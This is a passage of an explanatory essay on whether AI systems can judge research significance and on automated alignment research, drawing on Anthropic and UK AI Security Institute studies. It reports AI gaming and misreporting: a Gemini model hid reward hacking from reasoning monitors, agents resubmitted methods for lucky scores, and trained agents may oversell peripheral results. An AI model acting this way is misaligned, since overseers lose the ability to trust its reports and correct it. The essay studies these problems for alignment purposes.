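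| Whose preferences the model predicted | Trained on that person's ratings | Trained on the other person's ratings | Trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First PhD researcher | 77% | 75% | 54% |
| Second PhD researcher | 80% | 75% | 46% |

The two people had fairly similar taste, and a model trained on one person's ratings was almost as good at predicting the other's. The model trained on Haiku's ratings did about as well as guessing. Haiku is a small model that rated ideas on a different scale, so stronger AI judges might do better. Still, this result is a good reason not to assume that researchers would also like the ideas that AI judges favor, such as Scientific Thinker's.

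Gu and colleagues then trained idea-writing models on these predictions. One of the two researchers preferred their own model's idea to one from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other did in 17. A researcher with no preference would pick their own model's idea at least 19 times out of 30 by chance about one time in ten.

If an AI system models one person's taste in research, it is clear whose aims its judgments are meant to serve, which is not clear when research is judged by citations. But people can be wrong about what would serve their own aims. A regulator, for example, might pay for a trial that could not change its decision. A system that copies people's preferences will also copy these mistakes.

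### How to tell significance from popularity

High accuracy on a typical set of papers will not show that a model judges significance, because important papers are often popular too. Suppose that in 80 of 100 pairs the more popular paper is also the more significant one. A judge that only recognises popularity, but does so perfectly, will pick the more significant paper 80% of the time. So will a judge that really assesses significance and is right four times out of five:

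| | The 80 pairs where popularity and significance agree | The 20 pairs where they differ | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge of popularity | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Fairly good judge of significance | 64 | 16 | 80 |

Only the 20 pairs where they differ can separate the two judges. A useful test would therefore contain many such pairs, each matching an influential finding that later failed to replicate with a sound but rarely cited one that doctors or engineers came to rely on, for example. The model would have to choose without knowing how things turned out, which is hard to arrange with old papers because a modern language model has probably read about what happened next.

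Another test would keep the research the same but change the circumstances. In the earlier example of a regulator, a trial was worth 3.1 units when a harmful treatment would cause a loss of 50, but nothing when the loss would be 5. A model that understands significance should lower its rating of the trial when it learns that the loss is smaller. It should also lower its rating of studies of syphilis and climate when it learns that somebody has found the bacterium that causes the disease. It should raise its rating of the 1958 recipe for graphite oxide when it learns that physicists have isolated graphene. A model that relies on how impressive an abstract sounds would have no reason to change any of these ratings. Researchers can calculate the right answer for the trial, but a model could pass that part by knowing the formula and still have poor judgement about research that isn't tied to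 a decision.

The most convincing evidence would come from testing a model's judgment on research that nobody has done yet. A funder could run the test suggested earlier for expert reviewers, using a model's ratings instead of theirs and still including the low-rated proposals. Kanke's study did something similar on a small scale, but with AI auditors and experiments that took at most 45 minutes.

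Developers who want to use a model's ratings as a reward would need one more test, because a judge can be accurate on ordinary proposals and fail on proposals written to get high ratings. They could have researchers carry out random samples of ideas that Scientific Thinker wrote before and after training, without knowing which were which. If the judge's ratings rise after training but the results get no better, Scientific Thinker has only learned to write proposals that the judge rates highly.

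## What does this mean for alignment research done by AI?

People can't yet rely on AI systems to judge which research is worth doing, but they can have those systems do research and check the results themselves. Some researchers at AI companies hope to do this with alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Human researchers are few and slow compared with AI, so alignment research may fall behind if only humans do it.

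Verification is attractive partly because nobody has to trust the AI system. If it reports that a training method makes a model more honest, people can read the code, repeat the training, and test the model on questions the system never saw. The checks would then give them reason to believe the result, much as a mathematician can believe a Lean proof without knowing who wrote it.

A company has to decide whether a particular model is safe enough to release, but a verified result usually concerns a method, a score and some other models. Somebody still has to work out what the result implies about the company's model.

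### From a lower score to a safer model

Suppose a company's automated researcher invents a training method that makes a model lie less often about whether it has finished a task. The model lied in 20% of test tasks before the training and in 12% afterwards. Other researchers repeat the training, write new test tasks of the same kind, and find the same drop. The result is well verified, but it could still make no difference to the safety of the company's next model.

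The score might not track the lies people care about, because the model may have learned to lie in ways the test misses. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a similar case from Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google analysed a small training run that had put pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. The model used 61% fewer words related to reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). But signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks before the change there were 126 after it, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the suspicious words would have concluded that the model's behaviour had greatly improved.

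The effect also might not carry over to the next model. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weak one as its teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full potential. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days. The 0.97 was correct for the small models used in the experiment, but when Anthropic tried Claude's best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one method on Sonnet 4, with a simple way of scoring, so other methods might have worked.

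Finally, the result might not affect anything the company does. Suppose it will let a model work without human review only if the model lies in fewer than 5% of tasks. The same 40% drop can then have different consequences:

| Score before | Score after | What happens to human review |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | The company keeps it either way |
| 8% | 4.8% | The company drops it because of the new method |
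| 4% | 2.4% | The company drops it either way |

The company might still adopt the method in the first and last rows, because users benefit from fewer lies. Adopting it is also a decision, and it depends on whether the score tracks real lying and whether the method has bad side effects.

Researchers can test some of this:

| What has to be true | How to test it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
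| The score tracks real lying | Compare it with lies that people find in records of real use, or test it on models that researchers have trained to lie | Lies that nobody detects |
| The effect carries over | Try the method on larger models now, and on the next model once it exists | Whether the effect survives later training, and whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test |
| A decision depends on it | Ask the people responsible, in advance, what they would do at each score | Whether their rule is sensible |

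Suppose that before anyone checked the result, there was a 70% chance that the drop was real. If it was real, there was a 60% chance that the score tracked real lying. If that was also true, there was a 50% chance that the effect would carry over, and then a 40% chance that a decision depended on it. The chance of all four was

$$0.7\times0.6\times0.5\times0.4=0.084.$$

Verifying the drop replaces 0.7 with nearly 1, which raises the total from about 8% to 12%. If the people responsible then confirm that a decision depends on the result, the total rises to 30%. These numbers are invented, but confirming the least certain condition always raises the total the most. In this example, that condition is also the easiest to settle, since somebody only has to ask.

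### Ten failures that people had already described

In August 2026, Anthropic released a much larger study of automated alignment researchers, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The study covered ten kinds of misbehaviour that researchers had already studied widely, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and jailbreaks (obeying harmful requests that users have disguised). It used three to five benchmarks for each.

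Teams of five AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small models. Each method got about 30 minutes on one chip, and a team could work for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score of 1 each method closed:

$$\text{fraction closed}=\frac{\text{score after}-\text{score before}}{1-\text{score before}}$$

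A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 0.75 of the gap to 1. Results across the benchmarks were combined using the geometric mean, which penalises a method that does poorly on any of them. For example, a method that closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the original version of the study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that the winning methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further tests kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced misbehaviour in almost every comparison on Petri, an automated tool that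 tests models in simulated conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour.

These tests are good evidence that the scores reflected more than performance on the benchmarks used, and that the effects carried over to somewhat larger models. Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential, because methods that agents developed using only one benchmark did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 human researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing how well it worked. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

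The size of the agents' lead depends on the comparison. Anthropic says in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20%. The first number averages the best methods from several runs, while the second averages all the human ideas. Anthropic also found that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea. The agents also had about 150 attempts, so their best score was probably partly luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the contest as a direct comparison.

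Another experiment compared 30 runs in which agents started from a human idea with 30 runs in which they chose their own direction. The human ideas made no clear difference. But in every run, people had already chosen the failure and the benchmarks. The study therefore shows that agents can find good solutions to problems people set, but it does not test whether the agents could have chosen ten problems worth solving.

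Chen and colleagues originally wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human", determines whether a fix works. In the revised paper, they credit benchmarks that people specified in advance. This is more accurate, because fallible humans had to choose the benchmarks.

The agents sometimes cheated. Another AI system reviewed records of their work and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Most of these were resubmissions of the same method in the hope of a lucky score, and none became a reported result. This supports trusting checks instead of the agents, although Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

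They also had Claude Sonnet 5 help train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive, but here Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the model's Petri scores directly, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

The study's stated limits bear on whether its results matter. Benchmarks and Petri are only proxies for how models behave in real use, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. Some failures are also too new or too rare for anyone to have written a benchmark for them, so the agents have no score to improve. A failure that is minor in today's models could become dangerous in a more capable one.

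### Judging what a result implies

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute explain why judging what a result implies may be hard to hand over to AI. They call a research task crisp if it has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the answer, such as proving a theorem. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria. Some are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but on others human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible "aether", although they had no good evidence for it.

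Alignment researchers face many fuzzy tasks because they can't safely put a powerful model in a position to cause serious harm and see what it does. Instead, they study proxies, such as honesty tests or weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave, and judge how relevant the results are. In the example of the lying model, measuring the fall from 20% to 12% is a crisp task, but deciding what it shows about the next model is fuzzy.

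One proposed remedy is to break a hard judgement into smaller ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, including how relevant an experiment is to the next model's safety. If a reviewer overrates an experiment, any safety assessment that relies on it may be wrong, even if the experiment itself was done correctly.

They expect people to make most of these judgements at first, while agents work on measures that people have chosen. Later, the agents would propose their own measures and research directions, and people would act more like a funding body. Grant reviewers agree little about significance, so this is not very reassuring.

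In most sciences, researchers eventually correct their misjudgements, as physicists did with the aether. Bowkis and colleagues worry that an AI company could release a dangerous model before anyone notices the error. They also argue that if developers train agents to win human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Such an agent might learn to make peripheral results sound relevant.

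They support this mainly with arguments and historical examples, so it is hard to say how common or serious such errors would be. For common failures such as sycophancy, companies can learn a lot from how people use their current models. The argument is more worrying for behaviour that is rare or that a more capable model could hide.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is somewhat more optimistic. He divides research into three kinds according to how people can evaluate it:

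| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | An example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They see whether a score improves | Reducing a model's sycophancy score |
| Normal science | They run experiments, interpret the results and test new predictions | Finding out why a training method makes models more honest |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Working out which dangers a safety plan needs to cover |

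Carlsmith classifies research by which tests are available, not by how much original thought it requires. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. He thinks much alignment research resembles biology or physics, where people have a fairly good record of judging one another's work. He is most concerned about conceptual research, because people have a much poorer record of settling disagreements in subjects like philosophy.

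Carlsmith's classification is a helpful guide to how hard it is to tell whether alignment research is any good, and the August study belongs in its first row. But even in that row, somebody has to choose the score and decide what an improvement means, which is the kind of judgement that concerns Bowkis and colleagues.

### Reasons for optimism

People may be able to make these judgements without doing much of the research themselves. In the August study, people chose ten failures and agents then tried roughly 160 methods for each, so a few good choices by experts could direct a lot of work. An agent that works only on a problem people already want solved can't spend its time on easier questions that nobody cares about, as the researcher in the earlier incentive model did.

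Judging research may also be easier than producing it. A scientist can often recognise a good experiment that she would never have thought of. Carlsmith points out that an automated researcher would be very useful even if it only matched the best human experts, whose work other people already evaluate. AI systems could also help evaluate research, for example by debating a paper's weaknesses in front of a human judge.

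This is more convincing for correctness than for significance, because the researchers in the TASTE study agreed about which AI safety proposals were better only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Checking an objection that someone has raised is also easier than ruling out a more important one that everyone has missed.

Anthropic suggests that running many experiments could make up for a lack of research taste. An agent that can easily try hundreds of ideas may find the one that a more perceptive researcher would have tried first. But this only works if the best idea can be identified by a score. Anthropic chose its problem partly because it had a single objective measure of success, and says most alignment problems are not nearly as neat.

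Still, much useful alignment work has measurable goals. People already use models that flatter them, make things up or obey instructions hidden in a web page. A method that reduces these failures helps those people now, whether or not it works on later models. Carlsmith adds that automated researchers could run many experiments on how to evaluate research, which might make conceptual research easier to judge. Companies that want AI to develop drugs or new products also have commercial reasons to find better ways to evaluate its work.

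The optimistic case is therefore strong for failures that people can describe and measure, but much weaker for failures that nobody has thought of yet.

### Making the judgement explicit

A research team could state in advance which decision a result would change. Chen and colleagues already require each agent to write a short paper explaining its method and motivation before training a model, and the agent cannot change the paper after seeing the score. The team could add a sentence to this paper such as "The release team will stop human review if the next model lies in fewer than 5% of tasks." The release team would have to agree to this commitment, because an agent could attach an important-sounding decision to almost any experiment.

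This works like an informal value-of-information calculation and takes little effort, but it would be a bad rule to apply to all research. Researchers discussed how an AI system might deceive its developers before any model was capable enough to test the idea on, and they could not have named a decision that depended on it. A funder could reserve part of its budget for work like this.

People could also keep choosing the questions. The August study suggests that they should spend their time on failures and benchmarks rather than on suggesting methods, since human ideas for methods did not help the agents. But Chen and colleagues did not compare the failures they chose with ones that agents might have chosen, so they did not test whether human choice helps.

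Choosing the questions could also become a bottleneck. If an expert takes a month to select a failure and build good benchmarks for it, and a team of agents finishes working on it in two days, it would take 15 experts to keep one team busy. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict new failures from those in earlier generations of AI. People could then choose from its suggestions, which is probably quicker than starting from nothing. However, they might miss a danger the model left out.

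Research teams could also rate significance separately from correctness, as King proposes. Chen and colleagues tried something similar for two of the failures, sycophancy and power seeking, by rating novelty on its own. They had agents submit only methods that an AI judge considered novel enough. The best method's novelty score then rose by 25 points to 64 for sycophancy, and by 24 points to 66 for power seeking. On Petri, the novel method did much better than the original for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. A single score combining novelty and performance would have made this difference harder to see.

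A single rating for significance would probably be very noisy, as such ratings are for grant proposals. Reviewers could instead estimate the probability that the score tracks the behaviour, that the effect will carry over, and that a named decision will depend on it. They may disagree about these too, but later evidence can show who was right about some of them. For example, Anthropic could have asked reviewers how likely Claude's best method was to work on Claude Sonnet 4, then compared their answers with the disappointing result.

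Bowkis and colleagues propose testing AI systems on completed research projects that are too recent to be in their training data. The same projects could test how well people and AI systems predict which early results will carry over to larger models.
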